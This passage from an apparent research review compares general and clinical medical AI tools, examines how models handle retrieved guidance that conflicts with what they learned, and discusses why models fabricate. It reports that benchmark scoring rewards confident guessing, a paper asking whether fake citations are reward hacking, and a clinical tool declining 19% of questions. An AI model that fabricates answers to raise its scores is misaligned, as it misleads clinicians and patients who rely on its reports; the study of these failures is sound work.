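Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's paper follows up on a much more widely discussed one, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that answer doctors' questions by drawing on medical literature. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version on 12 June 2026, with newer models and a new test in which 12 doctors rated answers to 100 questions without knowing which system had written each answer. The questions were ones that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to its internal version of GPT.

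The table includes figures from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviews and the authors' replies. It also includes exam and HealthBench scores from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. GPT-5.2's MedQA score is the one Mandarapu and Kunkunuru cite.

| System | MedQA (500 questions) | HealthBench (500 prompts) | Doctors' rating, 1 to 4 (100 questions) |
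|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | Not tested | 3.27 |

All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the two clinical tools. They agreed less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89% to 95% of their ratings were within a point of each other. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, at 2.84, which the paper attributes to weak communication rather than weak knowledge.

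UpToDate's average is harder to interpret because the tool declined to answer 19% of the questions, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. A low average could therefore reflect refusals or poor answers. If the doctors gave every refusal the lowest mark of 1, UpToDate's actual answers averaged about 3.7, level with the best general model. If they marked refusals more generously, its answers averaged less.

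### The dispute over the comparison

One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model had graded the answers, and an OpenAI model had come top. Vishwanath and colleagues replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added the doctors' ratings. The reviewer replied that using leading models as both contestants and judges was still circular, and the team agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as their main evidence. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, similarly said in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) that automated graders "tend to reward family resemblance".

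MedQA and HealthBench are also public, so the general models may have been trained on their questions and answers. This was OpenEvidence's central criticism, and its founder, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the company had chosen not to train on the two benchmarks. The researchers accept that exposure is possible, but point out that the ranking was the same on the unpublished NYU questions.

The researchers queried the general models through APIs but typed every question into the clinical tools' websites by hand, because those tools had no API. The reviewer noted that a website's hidden instructions and length limits could affect the answers, and suggested matching the length or format of responses. The researchers declined, arguing that layout and length are part of what a doctor gets from each product.

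According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), OpenEvidence also demanded a retraction and an apology. It alleged that the NYU team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and published the paper after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal requires. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for a correct answer. The team had published its marking scheme but only some of the 100 questions.

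The source of the questions may matter more than any of this. The NYU questions came from clinicians using a version of GPT, and the GPT model did well on them. Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers three days after the NYU study was published. Less than two weeks later, that group, led by Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, posted a study with more than 600 questions from OpenEvidence's users. Doctors rated OpenEvidence above three general models on all five measures. OpenEvidence had supplied the questions and, according to Spichak, paid the doctors. Oermann noted that the NYU questions were short and OpenEvidence's were far longer.

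Other tests have also had mixed results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, blinded raters preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and to Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device. On NOHARM, a safety benchmark that Palmer describes, four clinical tools including OpenEvidence made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Most of those errors were omissions of something the patient needed.

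Mandarapu and Kunkunuru ran GPT-5.2 on the full HealthBench, where it scored 46.5%. The benchmark's own model answers scored about 47%. On HealthBench Consensus, which has fewer and less disputed criteria, GPT-5.2 scored 90.9%, so they conclude that the published 88.0% must come from that version. Vishwanath and colleagues told the reviewers that they had sampled from the full set, and a difference in grading could also produce such a gap. Either way, the ranking would stand if every system was tested with the same prompts and graders, but the scores can't be compared with other papers' HealthBench results.

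None of these comparisons isolates retrieval. OpenEvidence and UpToDate differ from the general models in their underlying model, instructions, sources and websites, and the companies don't publish the details. The NYU team also switched on the general models' search tools for every run, so those models weren't answering closed-book. Oermann told Palmer that retrieval systems can fetch the wrong references, which is plausible, but his study compared only systems that could search, and it didn't test a knowledge graph. To learn what retrieval contributes, researchers would have to run one model on the same questions first closed-book, then with passages, then with triples from a graph.

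## Does a model that is shown current guidance follow it?

Retrieving the current guideline may not change the model's answer. If the model's weights favour the 2016 aspirin advice and the prompt gives the 2022 advice, the model may answer from either source or mix the two. This is called a knowledge conflict. Retrieved documents can also contradict each other, and the weights can hold both versions of the advice. Most experiments study the simplest case, in which one statement in the prompt contradicts the answer the model would give without retrieved documents.

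### What decides between the weights and the prompt

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models, which newer ones have since replaced, on 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses listed in UpToDate. The models answered each question first without a document, then with one that contained either the true answer or an altered one. The altered doses were the true figure multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10.

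The models accepted most corrections from documents, but also many errors. When the document was right and GPT-4o's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 90% of the time. When GPT-4o was right and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 61% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus.

Models were less likely to follow a document that differed greatly from their own answer. Without a document, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, when the reference said 30 mg. It followed the document when it said 30 or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when it said 3, 12 or 300 mg. This is sensible protection against misprints, but it could also lead a model to reject a real revision that cut a dose tenfold.

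Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer. For each 10-point rise in the probability a model gave its own answer, the chance that it followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. Models also followed the document less when the prompt invited them to use their own judgement.

Making a model more sceptical of the documents it is shown can also make it reject correct ones. Wu, Wu and Zou tried a rule that compared how probable the model found its answers with and without the document and kept the relatively stronger one. For GPT-4o, the rate of adopting wrong documents fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, but the rate of rejecting right ones, the error that keeps a stale answer in place, rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

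Newer models almost always follow a statement shown to them on its own. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 general-knowledge questions, such as who directed a certain film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In a second version, the model first gave its own answer and then saw the sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this version, models followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 84.6% of obscure facts and 53.8% of famous ones.

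By analogy, a chatbot that has already told a patient to start aspirin may be harder to correct than one that reads the guideline first. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found that models predicting patients' breathing and circulation similarly leaned towards an earlier assessment placed in the prompt. Instructions that weakened this tendency did not make the models better at updating.

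A model told to use only the supplied text may still not do so. In *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), the prompt told GPT-5.2 to ignore its own knowledge, but it scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them.

### A bare statement, a passage or a graph

Graph retrieval often gives the model short template sentences, and some evidence suggests that models follow these less often than they follow a passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens making the same claim replaced the sentence, every model followed the prompt more often, by a median of 19 points. But rewording the question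 alone changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 points, so a result from one prompt template may not hold for another.

Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025) argue in *TruthfulRAG* that a model is more likely to follow outside facts when they are structured. Their software extracts triples from retrieved passages, links them into paths and adds descriptions of the entities. It then keeps the paths that make the model less certain of its answer, on the assumption that these contradict what the model learned in training. GPT-4o mini averaged 78.8% on four non-medical question sets with these paths and 68.6% with ordinary passages.

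The graph format may not explain the result. A text-based method that had the model compare the passages with what it learned in training scored 76.5%, and it came within a point of the graph method on the two other models tested. Some of the question sets also count a false statement in the prompt as the right answer, so a higher score partly measures how closely the model follows the prompt, even when the prompt is wrong.

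*GRACE*, by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), is a stricter test of graph evidence. It uses 4,028 questions with answers in Wikidata, a public general-purpose knowledge graph, and gives a model five versions of the relevant triples for each question. One version is intact, one lacks a necessary link, two contain distracting additions, and one replaces the true answer with a false one. When the link was missing, the correct choice was "insufficient information", which Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, chose 55.4% of the time.

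The model averaged 57.2% over all five versions, which implies about 57.6% on the four that supported an answer, even though the prompt contained all the triples it needed. Some of these errors may come from awkward machine-written questions, but the result suggests that retrieving the right triples is often not enough to get the right answer.

### Health pages that contradict each other

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) contains 920 pairs of real web pages that give opposite answers to 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps with weight loss. Experts had identified the right answers from scientific evidence. The table shows accuracy when the prompt held no page, one page or both.

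| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, correct second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3 8B (medical version of Llama) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Meditron3-Qwen 7B (medical version of Qwen) | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
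| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |

Both general open models did worse with the correct page than with none, possibly because the pages were long, averaging 2,347 words. Llama scored 70.0%, below the 73.5% it would have got by always answering "no". Both medical versions improved with the correct page, which suggests that medical training helps, although Thede and colleagues found no such advantage in their cancer trial study. Only one of the two medical versions resisted the incorrect page better than its base model.

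The 920 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse 81 questions and the significance tests treat them as independent. Zhang and colleagues describe the medical models as fine-tuned, so the results don't show what continued pretraining alone would do. The prompt also told the models to answer from the page, so a wrong answer after an incorrect page is partly a result of following that instruction.

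When both pages were present, GPT-4o scored 13 points higher if the correct one came first. A retrieval system that returns old and new guidance together could therefore give different advice depending on their order.

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) came closer to this situation in *Contradictions in Context* by retrieving PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025 for questions about medicines. They measured how much the wording of five open models' answers overlapped with official Australian patient leaflets. The overlap was 4% to 20% lower when the models were given abstracts that contradicted each other than when they were given the most relevant ones. But choosing the *least* contradictory abstracts caused an average drop about three quarters as large, so most of the drop probably came from using less relevant abstracts. Word overlap also can't distinguish an outdated dose from a current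 one.

### ChronoEvo: revised guidelines in the prompt

ChronoEvo, by Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, directly tests whether models apply a revision they have been shown. The researchers took the guideline series in TempoMed and kept pairs of editions in which the later one clearly revised the earlier. GPT-5 extracted the changed recommendations and rechecked each against both editions, which produced 1,709 revisions of 12 kinds from 308 pairs.

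The researchers set up three evidence conditions:

- **Full evidence:** the model sees the clinical topic, the old recommendation with its year, and supporting text from the new guideline with its year.
- **Prior only:** it sees the topic and the old recommendation.
- **Closed-book:** it sees only the topic.

The published scores cover only the first condition, so they don't show how much the new text helped. GPT-5 also graded each answer on three measures. Recognition means the answer reflects the direction or meaning of the change. Clinical correctness means it is consistent with the current recommendation. Full incorporation means it includes every clinically important part of the revision, such as who it applies to, the dose and the strength of the advice.

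Two invented answers about aspirin show that an answer can recognise a change in guidance without fully incorporating it or being clinically correct. The first, "The Task Force no longer recommends that people in their fifties routinely start aspirin; they should decide with their doctor", recognises the change and is broadly correct, but it doesn't fully incorporate the revision because it omits the 10% risk threshold and the exclusion of people with a raised bleeding risk. The second, "People in their fifties should not start aspirin", also recognises the direction of the change but is clinically incorrect.

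The table gives five of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognition | Clinical correctness | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, still gave clinically incorrect answers about one time in 12 with the current guidance in the prompt, and more than one in five of its answers left out or changed something important. The larger Qwen model scored only 2.8 points higher than the smaller one on clinical correctness and only 4.7 points higher on fully incorporating the guidance.

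GPT-5 had extracted the revisions, checked them and graded the answers, so the researchers asked two physicians to mark 300 answers without seeing its grades. The physicians judged that 92.3% of the answers recognised the revision, 79.3% were clinically correct and 52.0% fully incorporated the revision. GPT-5 had graded 57.3% of the same answers as fully incorporating it, so its grading was somewhat lenient. Of the 144 answers that the physicians judged incomplete, 61 were also clinically incorrect. The other 83 were still clinically correct, so full incorporation is a demanding standard, and clinical correctness is the better guide to harm. The researchers deliberately included extra cases of harder revisions in the sample, and both physicians were surgeons.

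### When old advice stays in the answer

Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, but 19.8% of its answers were clinically incorrect. At least two thirds of the incorrect answers must therefore have had a fault other than outdated content, such as a missing condition or a wrong threshold.

Qwen3-4B kept old advice most often when a revision adjusted an existing recommendation. It did so in 10.7% of cases where the strength or certainty of the advice changed, 10.6% where the advice now covered more people, and 9.2% where it covered fewer, compared with 3.0% for newly added recommendations. It fully incorporated the new guidance least often, in 41.1% of cases, when one recommendation replaced another.

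Zeng, Zhan and colleagues then told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over conflicting older guidance. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of answers that fully incorporated the new guidance went from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be chance. A prompt can discourage a model from repeating old advice, but it doesn't seem to make the model include every condition of the new advice.

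ChronoEvo doesn't isolate a conflict between current guidance and the model's weights, because the prompt also contains the old recommendation, which may be the source of some of the outdated content. A system that retrieved only the current edition might include less outdated content, while one that had to pick the right edition from many documents would probably do worse. The test also doesn't compare graph retrieval with continued pretraining, because it supplied guideline text rather than triples and no model was trained on the revisions.

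### Which revisions fit in a triple?

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues did not convert their revisions into triples, but their definitions of the 12 kinds of revision suggest roughly which kinds would be preserved.

| Kind of change | Revisions | Could a plain triple express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation added | 541 | Yes, if it has no conditions |
| Recommendation replaced | 73 | Yes, if one treatment simply takes another's place |
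| Recommendation removed | 75 | Only by deleting the old triple |
| Strength or certainty | 149 | Only with a different relation for each strength |
| More people covered | 104 | No, unless the group has its own node |
| Fewer people covered | 65 | No, unless the group has its own node |
| Threshold | 116 | No |
| Dose or schedule | 152 | No |
| Diagnosis | 177 | Sometimes, such as a new test for a disease |
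| Monitoring | 76 | Sometimes, but not how often to monitor |
| Procedure | 164 | Sometimes, but not how to carry it out |
| Other | 17 | Depends on the case |

The first three rows make up 689 revisions, or 40%. That probably overstates the share that unqualified edges can represent, since many new recommendations apply only to certain patients. Changes in strength, population, threshold and dose make up another 34%, and these need qualified edges or the guideline text. These changes include the kinds of revision for which Qwen3-4B most often kept old advice.

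A well-maintained graph might do better than text when new guidance replaces old. If a curator has swapped the old triple for the new one, the prompt contains a single answer, which can conflict only with what the model learned in training. No study in this report tests this.

### Why a good retriever can still leave many wrong answers

A simple formula combines the chance of finding a fact with the chance of using it:

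> accuracy = r × u + (1 − r) × p

Here r is the chance that the software retrieves the deciding fact, u is the model's accuracy when the fact is retrieved, and p is the model's accuracy when it isn't. The table applies the formula to 1,000 imaginary questions about changed guidelines. The values are illustrative, although 0.80 and 0.92 are close to the clinical correctness of Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.6 Sol in ChronoEvo.

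| Invented case | r | u | p | Right answers | Wrong, fact retrieved | Wrong, fact missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good retriever, weaker model | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 760 | 180 | 60 |
| Perfect retriever, weaker model | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Good retriever, stronger model | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 868 | 72 | 60 |
| Poor retriever, stronger model | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 613 | 33 | 354 |

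In the first case, the retriever finds the deciding fact nine times out of ten, yet almost a quarter of the answers are wrong, and in three quarters of those errors the right fact was in the prompt. A perfect retriever would add only 40 correct answers, while switching to the stronger model with the same retriever would add 108.

The r of 0.41 in the last row comes from a study of text retrieval, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), in which 18 medical experts checked the passages that a typical system retrieved for 200 questions. The top 16 passages covered 40.7% of the facts needed for good answers, and for 31% of the questions none of them was relevant. The 40.7% only approximates r because it is a share of facts, not of questions. It also comes from patient questions and exam-style cases, and this report has no comparable expert check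 for a medical knowledge graph.

How often a model follows the guidance it is shown depends on what else is in the prompt. In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered 86.3% of the dose questions correctly when given the right document alone, and 81.9% when four similar documents came with it. Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 71.9%.

The value of p also differs from closed-book accuracy, because irrelevant material can make a model worse. When the retriever missed a needed fact, Llama 3.1 8B included that fact in 39.4% of cases, compared with 46.7% when it answered closed-book. In one case, the question was whether a poison ivy rash is contagious. The software retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model used them in its answer.

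If c is closed-book accuracy, retrieval raises accuracy overall only when its gains outweigh this damage:

> r × (u − c) > (1 − r) × (c − p)

Retrieval helps a hypothetical weak model with c = 0.50, u = 0.80 and p = 0.45 if r exceeds about 0.14. For a hypothetical strong model with c = 0.88, u = 0.92 and p = 0.83, r must exceed about 0.56, because the possible gain (u − c) falls from 0.30 to 0.04 while the possible loss (c − p) stays at 0.05.

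This fits the results for GPT-5.4. Conventional text retrieval lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points on five sets of medical questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. When Kim and colleagues rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages, the loss shrank to 1.0 point on both kinds of test. Those tests mostly cover established medicine, where c is high. For a guideline that changed last month, c could be far lower, and even a mediocre retriever might help.

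## Which method leaves fewer confident fabrications?

A system that lacks a fact can say so or make something up, and accuracy scores count both as failures, so higher accuracy from retrieval or continued pretraining is weak evidence of less fabrication. The largest measured reductions in wrong answers come from getting a model to decline when it is unsure, which developers can do with either method. Retrieval has reduced false statements in some tests and increased them in others. The evidence on how continued pretraining affects fabrication is still mostly indirect.

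### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of computer scientist Adam Kalai, the preprint's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. *Nature* published a revised version of the preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both versions trace fabrication to next-word training and to the way developers score models afterwards.

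Suppose a model has read about a rare drug but never its dose, and 20 doses look equally plausible. If its probabilities match its evidence, it gives each dose 5%, and it will state a wrong one 95% of the time. Kalai and colleagues generalise this by comparing two tasks, producing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are true and half are errors picked at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. Their theorem is:

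> error rate when producing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the training text's on the statements the model accepts. Next-word training pushes δ towards zero. The example has 19 wrong doses, so the cut-off is 1/19, or about 5.3%, and the model rejects all 20 doses, including the right one. It misjudges every true statement, and these make up half the test, so the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/19 − 0, or about 95%.

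The theorem assumes error-free training text, so cleaning the data would not be enough to prevent hallucinations. For facts that follow no pattern, the researchers also show that the hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of them wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text mentions them often.

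References to published papers don't fit this account well. Models often invent references, even though other texts usually mention a paper several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such facts less well than a database of titles would. That is also an argument for looking up drug interactions in a graph.

Some theorists think fabrication is unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The 2025 preprint argues in response that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know". The two claims seem compatible, because the proof counts any departure from the true answer as a failure, while the preprint doesn't count "I don't know" as one.

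### What scoring does to a model that could decline

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors, and choose between versions by test score. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential benchmarks, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four others, including MMLU, give none. MedQA and PubMedQA also give none.

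Human raters may add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so the model learns to sound sure.

Kalai and colleagues measured the downside of caution on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, few of them medical. Each of four models answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. A wrong answer counted as a hallucination. The percentages here are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

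| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds. The checked version is probably better for patients, even though it would rank below the original on accuracy.

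The researchers' remedy is to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and declining costs nothing, a model with probability p of being right gains by answering only when:

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, a penalty that might suit a question about a dose. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but all four still had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, so a program that always declined would have scored higher.

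This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that scoring caused these models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and bad incentives, without separating them by experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because graph retrieval and continued pretraining supply knowledge but do not change the incentives.

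*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for saying "I don't know." Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The tests included mathematics problems, and it is not yet clear how well this behavior carries over to medical advice.

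### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

New medical facts are unfamiliar to the model, and some evidence suggests that teaching a model unfamiliar facts makes it fabricate more. Most later work cites the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which used supervised fine-tuning on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that is now long out of date.

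Researchers turned triples from Wikidata, a general-purpose knowledge graph, into questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what a language model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers per set. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model for up to 50 passes on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

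The test questions were about other facts. The researchers scored answers by exact match with the correct answer and treated lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination. In the main experiment, the training data included no examples of declining to answer.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm, since the model had learned few of them. Harm came with longer training. A simple equation fits test accuracy, in percent, closely:

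> accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

By this equation, if half the facts in a training set are unknown to the model, learning them lowers its accuracy by about four points. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end. The worst case was a training set of only unknown facts. Of the questions whose answers it had known reliably before fine-tuning, the model correctly answered 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

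The damage also extended to kinds of question that were absent from the training set. For example, learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning a habit of giving answers that nothing in its earlier training supports.

Training can also teach a model to decline to answer. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to the unknown training questions, the model began to decline test questions too. This table gives the result for the half-unknown set as percentages of all test questions, calculated from the published figures.

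| Answers given for unknown facts in training | When training stopped | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | Early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The true answers | After 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | After 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the change removed about 35 wrong answers and about seven right ones per 100 questions. But it doesn't teach the model new facts, so it doesn't help a hospital that wants its model to cover this year's trials.

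Later results are mostly consistent with this. Gekhman and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning on well-known facts made models more accurate than fine-tuning on obscure ones. They cite another in which a model became less factual after fine-tuning on answers that a retrieval system had written, presumably because those answers contained facts new to the model. The developers of Llama 3 chose fine-tuning examples that matched what the model already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism in which learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more probable even in unrelated contexts.

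The size of the effect is less certain. The 2024 experiment used only one model, PaLM 2-S, and the answers were a few words long. In the cancer trial study by Thede and colleagues, fine-tuning on new results seriously damaged neighbouring knowledge in only one of five models. This evidence is more relevant to medicine, and it suggests that the risk depends heavily on the model.

### Does continued pretraining have the same effect?

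Gekhman and colleagues think models acquire most of their facts in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts. On that view, continued pretraining is a safer way to add facts than fine-tuning, but they did not test it.

There is a reason to expect less harm from continued pretraining than from supervised fine-tuning. Every fine-tuning example is a question followed immediately by a confident answer, which teaches a model to answer even when it couldn't have known the answer. Journal abstracts don't have that form. Continued pretraining might even protect a model if it made the new facts familiar before any fine-tuning on questions.

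There is also reason to expect some harm from continued pretraining. The theorem about facts that appear once applies to any next-word training, so a model trained on text that reports each trial result a single time should learn the general form of many facts but recall few of them reliably. Text that states each knowledge-graph triple once would be the extreme case. Rewording each fact many times improved recall in several of the experiments on new events and should help here too.

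Existing measurements are not enough to tell which method leaves fewer confident fabrications. Ovadia and colleagues' models chose among four options, although the study is often listed among those that link new knowledge to hallucination. Öncel and colleagues counted answers that went from right to wrong on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. O'Neill and colleagues came closest, because their models often mixed later facts into wrong answers, which is a kind of fabrication, but they mainly used supervised fine-tuning. A direct test would continue a model's pretraining on new abstracts, ask it open questions about facts it used to know, let it decline to answer, and have physicians mark the answers.

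There is also little evidence on whether medical models fabricate less than general ones. In the guideline test by Guan and colleagues, MedGemma 4B chose made-up distractors slightly less often than its general counterpart, but the test was multiple choice, and MedGemma's training included more than continued pretraining.

### Retrieval under expert review

The most careful count of false statements comes from the audit of text retrieval by Kim and colleagues, discussed earlier. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B each answered the audit's 200 questions with and without retrieval, and GPT-4o split the 800 answers into single statements. Nine medical residents and clinical fellows then marked each statement as factual or not, without knowing which model had written the answer or whether it had used retrieval.

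A statement failed if it contradicted the expert answer or established knowledge, or if the marker judged it implausible or unverifiable. The count of failures therefore mixes stale statements with invented ones. There was no category for declining to answer.

| Model | Answers free of false statements, closed-book | With text retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 38.5% |

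GPT-4o did slightly worse on this measure with retrieval. The six-point difference is 12 answers out of 200, which could be chance, and the markers agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51). The share of statements that were factual fell by less than two points for either model. The audit is therefore weak evidence that retrieval causes fabrication, and it does not support the common assumption that retrieval prevents it.

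A real document can lead to a false claim. GPT-4o told one user that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited gave people 400 mg to measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and did not address which dose was safest. For Llama, 94.0% of the statements that cited a relevant passage were factual, compared with 85.3% of those that cited an irrelevant one. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, at 97.1% against 95.2%. These are associations, and harder questions may lead to both worse searches and worse answers.

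Kim and colleagues' later, repaired system searched with the model's draft answer instead of the question and used a filter trained on the experts' judgements. On 45 published clinical cases, 91.1% of Llama's statements were factual with the repaired system, compared with 87.4% with ordinary retrieval and 88.8% with no retrieval. The gain over ordinary retrieval has a 95% interval from −1.0 to 8.5 points, so this too may be chance. A wrong draft answer can also misdirect the search. In one child's case, the draft suggested parvovirus, so the search missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.

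### When the prompt does not hold the answer

If retrieval misses the deciding fact, the best result is usually for the model to say so. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that models given insufficient context often answer wrongly instead of abstaining. Similarly, in the GRACE test, which used triples, Qwen3.5 recognised a missing link only about 55% of the time.

According to the 2025 preprint, search alone doesn't eliminate confident fabrications. Its argument about scoring applies to any model, including one that retrieves, so a test that gives no credit for declining to answer still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

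In the invented case of the good retriever and weaker model, the retriever missed the deciding fact in 100 of 1,000 questions, and the model got 40 of those right and 60 wrong from its weights. If the model had declined 55 of the 100 at random, it would have got about 18 of the other 45 right and 27 wrong, giving up 22 right answers to avoid 33 wrong ones. A model that could tell its good guesses from its bad ones would do better.

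Many systems, including ReGraM, keep answering when they lack supporting evidence. After Kim and colleagues' filter rejected every passage, the model answered without any. Unless such a system flags the missing evidence, readers cannot tell the answer from a supported one.

### Graph retrieval on cancer questions

The largest measured gain from a graph in this area is in *Knowledge graph–based thought* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Its system, KGT, chooses a route through the graph before looking anything up. A language model identifies the starting entity in the question and the type of answer needed, such as a drug. Software then finds the shortest routes between the entity's type and the answer's type on a map of the graph's structure, and keeps the route whose wording is closest to the question. A model writes a query for that route, discards irrelevant results and turns the rest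 into sentences.

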